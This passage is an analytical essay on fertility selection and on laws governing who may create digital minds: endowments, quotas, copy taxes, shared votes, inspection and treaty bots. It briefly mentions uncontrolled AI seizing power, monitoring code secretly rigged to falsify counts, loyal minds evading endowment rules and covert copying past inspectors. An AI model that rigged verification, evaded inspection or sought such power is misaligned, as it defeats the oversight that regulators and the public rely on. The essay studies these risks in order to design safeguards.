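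Hanson expects groups like the Amish and Haredim to replace today's dominant culture unless human-level AI arrives soon. He compares them to the early Christians, who in his view outbred the rest of the Roman Empire. If the Amish kept growing at about 3.2% a year, their average since 2017, they would outnumber today's US population of roughly 340 million in about 215 years. At last year's slower rate, that would take about 270 years. Hanson fears that democracy, gender equality, sexual freedom, legal due process and open inquiry could then disappear, at least for a while. He also lists pacifism, although he elsewhere describes Amish-like groups as pacifist.

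Hanson argues that a group needs insularity as much as births. He notes in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that whole nations once had distinctive cultures and still converged on the same habits, including small families. The Amish limit cars, phones, the internet and outside schooling, which would expose their children to other people's values. In the earlier post *The Insular Fertile Future*, he was less sure that such groups could keep growing, because so many of their young people left.

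A reader of *Bow To Our Future Overlords* objected that 300 million Amish could not all live in small farming communities. Land would become too expensive for large families, or the Amish would have to move to cities, where their children would encounter mainstream culture. This seems a serious problem for any forecast that assumes the present growth rate will continue for two centuries. Hanson accepts that these groups would face obstacles in running an entire economy, but thinks they are still better placed than any rival he can identify. He also worries that the larger society might force them to adopt its ways while the groups are still small. His forecast may never get a proper test, because companies already sell the work of AI agents.

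### Does fertility have to recover?

The more general question behind Hanson's forecast is whether selection will eventually bring birth rates back up if people from large families tend to have large families themselves.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models people who get their preferences from their parents and their lifestyles from society at large. When a lifestyle with few children appears, everyone it suits adopts it, and births fall. People who still prefer many children then make up more of each generation, so births recover. But if society keeps producing new lifestyles that draw each generation away from parenthood, fertility can stay low indefinitely.

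Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, used genetic inheritance to forecast world population. Their forecast relies on the fact that most children come from larger-than-average families. Suppose half of all women have no children and half have four. The average is two, but every child comes from a family with four children. If children partly inherit their parents' fertility, the next generation will average more than two.

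Collins and Page write the change over one generation as

Δ*f* = *h*²(*θ* − *f*),

where *f* is average fertility, *θ* is the average size of the families that children come from, and *h*² is the share of the variation in fertility that is due to genes. Studies of twins and families put *h*² between about 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for random counts. In that distribution, *θ* is always exactly one child more than *f*. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, so a country at 1.5 would be back at the replacement level of about 2.1 in two generations.

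They replaced the United Nations' assumption that fertility in rich countries fluctuates around a long-term average with this equation. This raised their median forecast for European fertility at the end of the century from 1.83 to 2.46 children per woman, and their forecast for world population in 2100 from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. They admit that new technology or lifestyles, such as attractive virtual reality, could delay the recovery.

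The equation has an obvious weakness, which is that fertility always rises. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, point out that this contradicts the last half century in developed countries. They argue that inheritance alone does not guarantee growth. A group with high fertility has to replace itself with children who also have high fertility, so it shrinks if

*pF* < 1,

where *F* is the number of daughters per woman and *p* is the fraction of them who keep the group's habits. This assumes that nobody joins from outside.

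Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters can switch from high to low fertility or the reverse. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of these daughters also have high fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of these switch to high fertility. A calculation from these rates shows that the mix settles at about three quarters high-fertility women, and the population then shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though parents and children resemble each other closely.

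That mix matters more to the selection argument than the total does. Most of the dispute is about whether the human population will grow, but values can shift in a shrinking population too. In the example, high-fertility women would become more common if they started as a small minority, but their share would level off well below 100% because some of their daughters keep switching.

The Amish pass the test easily. Five children means about 2.5 daughters, and if 85% of them stay, that leaves 2.1, so the group roughly doubles each generation. It would keep growing even if half its children left. A fall in births could stop this growth, and such falls are common. Arenberg and colleagues found that in surveys of 48 countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, fertility fell from older to younger generations of women in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups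 by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and fertility fell in every group.

In American religion, people changing their minds has outweighed differences in birth rates. Arenberg and colleagues report that religious Americans have consistently had more children than other Americans, yet the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. A 2020 paper they cite, by Vogl and Jeremy Freese, found that differences in fertility do make society more conservative on family values. But American support for same-sex marriage rose sharply over the same decades, so this effect was much too small to set the direction of change.

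The newest model in the dispute supports Hanson's view. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) let parents choose both how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their identity. In their simulations, groups with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows again, and Muslims become the world's largest religious tradition within ten generations. However, their forecast for the total US population shows growth when they group Americans by religion and decline when they group them by race. This is partly because they use 2023 birth rates for the racial groups, but use the completed family sizes of older women, who had their children before much of the recent decline in fertility, for the religious groups. The predicted shift in group shares is more believable than the forecast for total population.

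### Where digital minds differ

The richest men in Clark and Hamilton's English sample left only about twice as many children as the poorest, though they were many times richer. Pregnancy and childcare limit family size no matter how rich the family is. An owner with a hundred times as much compute can run a hundred times as many minds of the same kind. So if owners wanted as many minds as they could afford, wealth would affect the number of minds they ran far more than it affected the number of children men had in England.

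The main economic reason for small families would also disappear. Parents who want educated children have to pay for about 20 years of upbringing per child. Copying a digital mind avoids that cost, so a wealthy owner would not have to choose between one skilled descendant and several unskilled ones.

Parents today also have little financial reason to have children, because they do not own what their children earn. In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson suggests letting investors pay parents to raise profitable children. Owners of digital workers already have this incentive, since they keep the revenue. A billionaire who wants only one child might still pay for a million digital workers. The demographic transition is therefore poor evidence about minds that people create for profit. It is better evidence about minds that people might create because they want descendants, since it suggests that many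 rich people would rather spend their money on other things.

Human inheritance also mixes the values of two parents. A devout man who marries a skeptic may raise children who are devout, skeptical, or mildly religious. Arenberg and colleagues simplify their main model by counting only the mother's type, and an exact copy of a digital mind fits that model better than a human child does. A designed mind, however, could have more than two "parents".

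Selection changes human values slowly because a generation lasts 25 or 30 years. In that time, schools, friends and fashions can change opinions far more than a modest difference in family size does. Operators could produce many generations of digital minds in the time it takes to raise one child, which would give selection a better chance of keeping up with cultural change. But ideas could also spread faster among digital minds.

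Amish children choose whether to join the church when they are nearly grown. A copy of a digital mind would already belong to its lineage, so the lineage could start with perfect retention. Keeping its members might be harder. The Amish retain their children partly by limiting contact with outsiders, but a lineage that works for outsiders to support itself would have to let its minds deal with them every day.

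## Rules on who may create minds, and whether they would hold

Human families grow slowly enough that most governments don't regulate their size. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that governments could leave the creation of digital minds unregulated too, because rapid, cheap reproduction would cause problems much sooner than it does in human populations. Any law on who may create minds would also affect whose values spread, whatever lawmakers intended.

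### The case for regulation

Much of the case for regulating who may create minds has little to do with values. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A guaranteed income for everyone would soon require limits on reproduction too. Firms or states that create minds for profit may lack a parent's affection for them, so the law would have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would be bad.

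Asking new minds for their consent would not be enough to prevent exploitation. If employers wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could accept harsh terms and copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think the freedom to reproduce would need adapting for digital minds, much as campaign finance laws restrict the political speech of billionaires and corporations.

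The essay *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes that paper's proposals as too conservative and too anthropomorphic because they try to apply the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world its concepts do not fit. One of the two men who wrote the paper replied in the essay's discussion that the list of proposals was the working outline of a book they had abandoned. The criticism is serious for anyone drafting a law, because most possible rules require officials to count minds, copies or creators, and a limit of 100 minds, for example, would not stop an owner from running 100 very fast ones.

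In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early to call for government regulation, and they expected none until AI came close to a human-like personal assistant. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks on their own, so that expectation may soon be tested.

### What a required endowment would do

A government might require creators to give each new mind some wealth, so that none starts life destitute. Bostrom, Shulman and Hanson do not work out how such a rule would affect values, so the argument below is original and its numbers are invented.

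Suppose a creator has 1,000 units of wealth and hardware costs one unit per mind. With no endowment requirement, the creator can make 1,000 minds. If the law requires an endowment of nine units for each mind, each one costs ten units and the creator can afford only 100. Those minds own 900 units between them. If they share the creator's values, they will use the money much as the creator would have, so the lineage is smaller but still holds the 900 units. If they have other values, that wealth no longer serves the creator's values.

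The rule would stop anyone with less than ten units from creating a mind, including an emulation like Hanson's contract lawyer, who had only a copy's future wages to offer a lender. She could try to borrow the endowment too, but a mind that owes its whole endowment to a lender is no better off than one without any, so the law would probably forbid this. Values would then spread less through people eager to copy themselves and more through people who were already rich.

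Requiring an endowment for each new mind would also slow population growth. Suppose a new mind costs ten units, one for hardware that earns 20% a year and nine for an endowment that the law keeps in safe assets earning 5%. Each mind and its endowment then bring in 0.65 units a year, so a lineage that spends all its income on new minds grows by 6.5% a year, compared with 20% without the rule. A less productive lineage, whose hardware earns 10%, grows by 5.5% with the rule and 10% without it. The rule therefore cuts the more productive lineage's lead from ten percentage points to one, and that lineage takes about nine times as long to grow from 1% of the population to half.

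This slowdown comes from the low return on safe assets. If minds could invest their endowments at 20%, the population would be a tenth as large but grow as fast as before.

Creators would also gain more from making sure that their minds agreed with them. A worker that owns nothing can disagree with its owner without taking wealth away from the owner's cause. Under the rule, a creator keeps 855 units of endowment on its side if 95% of its minds are loyal, but only 450 if 50% are. A creator at 50% could spend 470 of its 1,000 units on better training and testing, raise loyalty to 95%, and still finish slightly ahead. A law meant to make new minds independent could therefore encourage people to create minds that think as they do.

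The rule could concentrate values or mix them, depending on how well creators can control the goals of the minds they create. If control is poor, the rule moves wealth from rich creators to minds with other convictions, which can use it to found their own lineages. If control is good, rich lineages keep nearly everything and poorer ones cannot get started.

Loyal minds could also defeat the rule by giving their endowments back to their creator. If each new mind returned its nine units and the creator used them to endow the next one, 1,000 units would pay for 991 minds. A regulator would have to lock up the endowments, perhaps by letting each mind spend only the income.

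### Loans, quotas and taxes

A ban on borrowing to pay for copies would slow the people in Hanson's story who are poor but willing to copy themselves. If each copy of the lawyer saved $20,000 a year, it would need five years to buy the $100,000 worth of hardware for another copy. The family would double every five years and take half a century to reach 1,000 members. With loans, it could grow as fast as factories produced the hardware and clients provided the work.

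Investors could easily get around a ban that covered only loans to minds, because a company can buy hardware and run its own workers on it without lending them anything. Such a ban would therefore favor companies that own their workers over minds that borrow in their own names, and owners' values would gain at the expense of those of eager copiers. It might also hurt ordinary people who had invested in lending to emulations. Hanson noted that such investments would make up for lost wages only if the law gave lenders enough freedom, for example to refuse a loan to any mind whose copies had deliberately defaulted.

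Quotas would do more to weaken the link between people's wealth and the number of minds they create. If nobody could create more than 100 minds, a billionaire would have no advantage over anyone else who could afford 100. But the number would still depend on how willing people were to create minds. In a country of a million people, if 1% used their full quota and nobody else created any minds, those 10,000 people would create a million digital minds.

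The law would also have to decide whether new minds got quotas of their own. If every mind could create two others, the lineages that did so soonest would have the advantage. A lineage that produced a new generation every year would have 1,024 minds in its tenth generation, while one that waited ten years would have produced only two by then. If descendants had to share their original creator's quota, growth would stop at 100. If people could sell their unused quotas, the rich would buy them, and wealth would again affect who could create more minds.

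Hanson thought it best to allow unrestricted copying of emulations. If voters forced politicians to act, he wanted them to tax emulations and their copies rather than prohibit copying, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with untaxed copying but faster than with no copying, so in principle almost everybody could gain. He admitted that governments have trouble identifying who loses from a change and often miss deals that would benefit everyone.

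A tax on copies would not necessarily change which attitudes became most common. In the earlier example, the lawyer accepted copies at any wage above $30,000. If a tax of $50,000 on each copy were borrowed at 10%, like the price of the hardware, it would add $5,000 a year in interest and raise that minimum to $35,000. Wages would stop falling a little sooner, but the profession would still fill up with copies of whoever accepted the lowest wage.

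The form of the tax also matters, and a government that wanted to slow value drift should tax the creation of minds rather than their existence. Suppose each mind costs one unit, and two lineages earn 20% and 10% a year on their minds and reinvest everything. A yearly tax of 0.05 units per mind cuts their growth to 15% and 5%. The gap between their growth rates is still ten percentage points, so their shares change about as fast as before. A one-time tax of one unit on each new mind doubles the price and halves the growth rates to 10% and 5%. The gap is then five points, and their shares change about half as fast.

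In a footnote, Hanson pointed out that a tax on copies would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. The copies would work for low wages, while many of the humans who received the money would live on investments. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might provoke a revolt.

### Votes that copies cannot multiply

If a creator had to share one vote with all its copies, people would still be free to create minds but could not win elections by doing so. Hanson noted that a large family of copies would at least have an obvious candidate to represent it in a legislature.

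A rule that applied only to copies would be easy to evade. A political party could design a million minds with different names, memories and tastes that all supported its program. To stop this, the law would have to depend on who paid for a mind as well as how closely it resembled others. But a mind can change its views later. Two copies who had lived apart for 30 years might support opposing parties, and if they shared a vote, at least one of them would go unrepresented.

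Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This seems to rule out giving copies a smaller say. They allow exceptions for strong practical reasons, such as a law that limits the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that people have little reason to make them. They also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. The case for this is strongest when the copies are new and weakens as they build separate lives, so a fair law might have to let copies earn their own votes over time. A creator willing to wait could then still win elections, but only if the copies remained loyal until they could vote.

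### Enforcement inside a country

Inspectors would probably start with hardware, since digital minds can't run without it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any machine that can run digital minds, even a privately owned one. Otherwise someone could secretly create, imprison or kill minds inside a computer.

They suggest that digital minds could do the inspecting and then forget what they had seen, like the treaty inspectors Shulman imagined. Each would report only whether it had found a crime, and everyone could examine its source code beforehand. But they think wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Hanson expected covert copying even under a world government.

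A little covert copying would not necessarily make the law ineffective. Suppose the law-abiding population grows by 6.5% a year, as in the endowment example, and a secret lineage that starts at a millionth of its size grows by 20%. The secret lineage would take about 116 years to become half the population, and long before then it would need more chips and electricity than anyone could easily conceal. Large populations are much easier to police than small ones. This helps enforce a law about value drift, but it helps much less with a law against cruelty, because a single hidden computer could hold many victims.

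Punishing violators could be harder than detecting them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of personal punishment does not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, such as the members of a superorganism. Governments might have to threaten the goal itself or punish the minds' creators. If a superorganism had members in several countries, no single government could stop it.

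### Competition between countries

Suppose one country adopts the endowment rule and its neighbor does not. They start equally rich and reinvest everything they earn. If the country with the rule grows by 6.5% a year and its neighbor by 20%, the neighbor will be about 11 times as rich after 20 years. Creators who dislike the rule will also want to move there.

Bostrom and Shulman therefore oppose unilateral rules so burdensome that the most conscientious countries or companies fall behind. They add that a society with access to unclaimed resources, especially in space, could soon dwarf the others and could then easily coerce them. Hanson likewise thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulations until some country allowed them.

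But some rules cost a country much less than others. Requiring copies of a mind to share one vote does not slow the economy, and requiring an endowment for each new mind costs little wealth if the minds can invest it freely. A country could keep such rules for a long time beside a neighbor without them. A strict quota on profitable workers would be much harder to keep.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread across most of the world without anyone having to prefer that way of life. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi names three conditions, any one of which might prevent such a future: a world government,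 strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

A world government could forbid practices that would otherwise give a country an advantage. It might form by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar jump today could leave one country with nearly all of it. Political units have grown larger over history, but no state has ever ruled the world. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts how the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons also failed in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union then both kept developing their own. No state wanted to trust a world authority while others had the bomb or could soon build it.

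In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi suggested that states might agree on which digital minds people may create, even without a world government. Countries have sometimes coordinated this way, as they did to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi also describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licenses and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and policed the system themselves. Rules on digital minds would be harder to police, because a government cannot see what is running in a foreign data center the way a fisher can see a stranger's boat in his spot.

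Each side also needs to know that the other will keep its promises. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement. They could also build a "treaty bot" together, an AI system that enforces the terms. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled country could design the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it, which would reduce the risk of hidden functions that only one side could detect. This fails if the less skilled country cannot build a good enough bot.

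A program that counts the minds in a data center could contain hidden functions that falsify the count. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote code to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The code had to appear sound to expert judges while secretly accepting fakes, so that a country could pretend to disarm. The winning program changed the amount of data it analyzed, which let objects with very little nuclear material pass as warheads. Programming languages that allow formal proofs would help, but people could still misunderstand what had been proved.

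If defenders had a strong advantage, countries would not need to agree on rules for creating digital minds. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life while farmers took over the continents, until ships could reach them. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi imagined states with different laws on digital minds, each with a bomb so destructive that nobody dared to attack. Each state could keep its own laws, no matter how uncompetitive those laws made it.

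However, a country that is safe from attack could still see its share of the world's minds shrink. Assadi acknowledged that the most eager claimants could end up with most of the territory in space without fighting anyone. Selection would also continue among the lineages inside each country, so a country with a strong defense could keep its rules but would still need good ones.

### A lower bound on the risk

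Assadi argues that if none of the three conditions holds, an evolutionary future is unavoidable. Its probability is therefore at least

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the probability that there is no world government, *b* is the probability that there is no strong coordination if there is no world government, and *c* is the probability that defenders have no strong advantage if there is neither.

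Assadi gives no numbers, but if *a* were 80%, *b* 60% and *c* 50%, the lower bound would be 24%. These figures assume that humans survive and keep control. A 10% chance that humanity dies out or that uncontrolled AI systems seize power first would lower the bound to about 22%.

The conditions in the definitions matter because a world that fails to form a government may also be bad at making treaties, so *b* should be higher than the chance of weak coordination in general. Mistakenly using a general chance of 40% for *b* would lower the bound from 24% to 16%.

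The result is a minimum because a world government might allow the competition to continue or might collapse. Assadi points out that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth can support life. The bound falls below 1% only if someone is very confident about at least one condition or fairly confident about all of them. For example, if each condition has an 80% chance of holding when the previous ones fail, the bound is 0.8%.

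The formula is reliable only if competition always wins when all three conditions fail. But Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at some cost to their economies, and that competition has not stopped them. He suspects this freedom is temporary. People are now much richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for selection to produce the best institutions for any one stage. If wealth eventually stopped growing and populations caught up, countries might no longer be able to afford such choices. This is plausible over very long periods, but it does little to show whether a particular law on copying would last 50 years.

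### The case against control

In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that governments should welcome the selection that these rules would slow. He thinks the world's dominant culture is losing its ability to sustain itself because there are too few distinct cultures and too little selection among them. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. A fast-growing population of digital minds in a competitive economy could restore selection among cultures. He expects the cultures of these minds to dominate the world quickly and sees this as the most likely solution, though he doubts that such minds will arrive in time.

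Hanson criticizes two kinds of restriction. Some people want to keep digital minds subservient to humans and stop their cultures from departing from ours, which "looks a lot like slavery" to him. He points out that human parents shape their children's culture only while the children are young, after which each generation is free to change it. Other people want strict limits on all reproduction, human or digital, to avoid a world of minds living at subsistence. He objects that this would leave cultures to drift without correction, and that its supporters trust governments to manage the results.

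The comparison with slavery is a strong objection to laws that dictate what digital minds may believe or whom they must serve. It is a much weaker objection to a required endowment, which would give a new mind property, or to a tax that applied equally to all creators. Its strength against a ban on copying is in between, because a ban would restrict the freedom of existing minds as well as firms and states.

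A larger gap in Hanson's argument about culture is that selection favors cultures that last and spread, and these may not be good. A commenter on the post imagined a hunter-gatherer who saw the modern world and found much of it incomprehensible, but still recognized families, love and beauty. The commenter contrasted this with a future descended from housekeeping machines, full of spotless, empty houses, where the visitor would find nothing to care about. Another commenter asked why cultures fit enough to dominate the world would let weaker humans keep useful resources.

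Hanson had partly answered the second question in his 1994 paper. Short people do not kill tall people, he wrote, because the two groups live and work together and because any group that started such a massacre might be the next victim. Violence is more common between separated groups, so he advised against banishing emulations to space or the sea, or treating them as property. This advice is sensible for copies of human brains with human friends, but less reassuring for designed minds without such friends.

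He also warned that delay could make matters worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held emulation back, so the first people scanned after a ban could fill more jobs with copies before anyone else caught up. If the world's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, they would have nearly 400 times as much hardware available after a five-year ban. A ban that eventually failed could therefore concentrate values more than no ban. A tax avoids this because the number of copies can rise gradually while it is in force.

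Carlsmith worries about the power that effective control would require. To protect good values from more competitive ones, a government might have to forbid the creation of certain minds and limit reproduction, economic growth, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who favor such control usually imagine their preferred version, but they might get tyranny, incompetence, stagnation, or something like a guild that keeps newcomers out to protect its own members. He is also not sure that control is possible, since selection acts on individuals, firms, ideas and institutions at once.

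Philosophers have raised similar objections to a single world authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes the fear, dating back to Immanuel Kant, that such an authority would become an inescapable tyranny, and the fear that it would erase distinct cultures. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, since it would have no rivals. Its rulers could forbid all change, which is easier than working out which changes would threaten them. For this reason, Assadi thinks international coordination may be a more promising aim than world government.

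Carlsmith favored constraints on minds that value only expansion, and he largely agreed when a listener compared this to how liberal democracies already constrain capitalism. But democracies rely on voters, courts and a free press to restrain the people who enforce the rules, and a government could weaken all of these by creating loyal minds. A law on creating minds would therefore need to restrict the state at least as much as it restricts everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any AI police or army, so that nobody can use it to stage a coup.

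How much power a government needs to enforce a rule depends on what its officials have to find out. To make copies share a vote, they need a reliable record of who created each voter. To tax new minds, they also need to know what is running in large data centers. But to ban minds with dangerous values, they would have to examine what every new mind wanted and decide which desires were acceptable. Officials with that authority could use it against any mind that opposed them.
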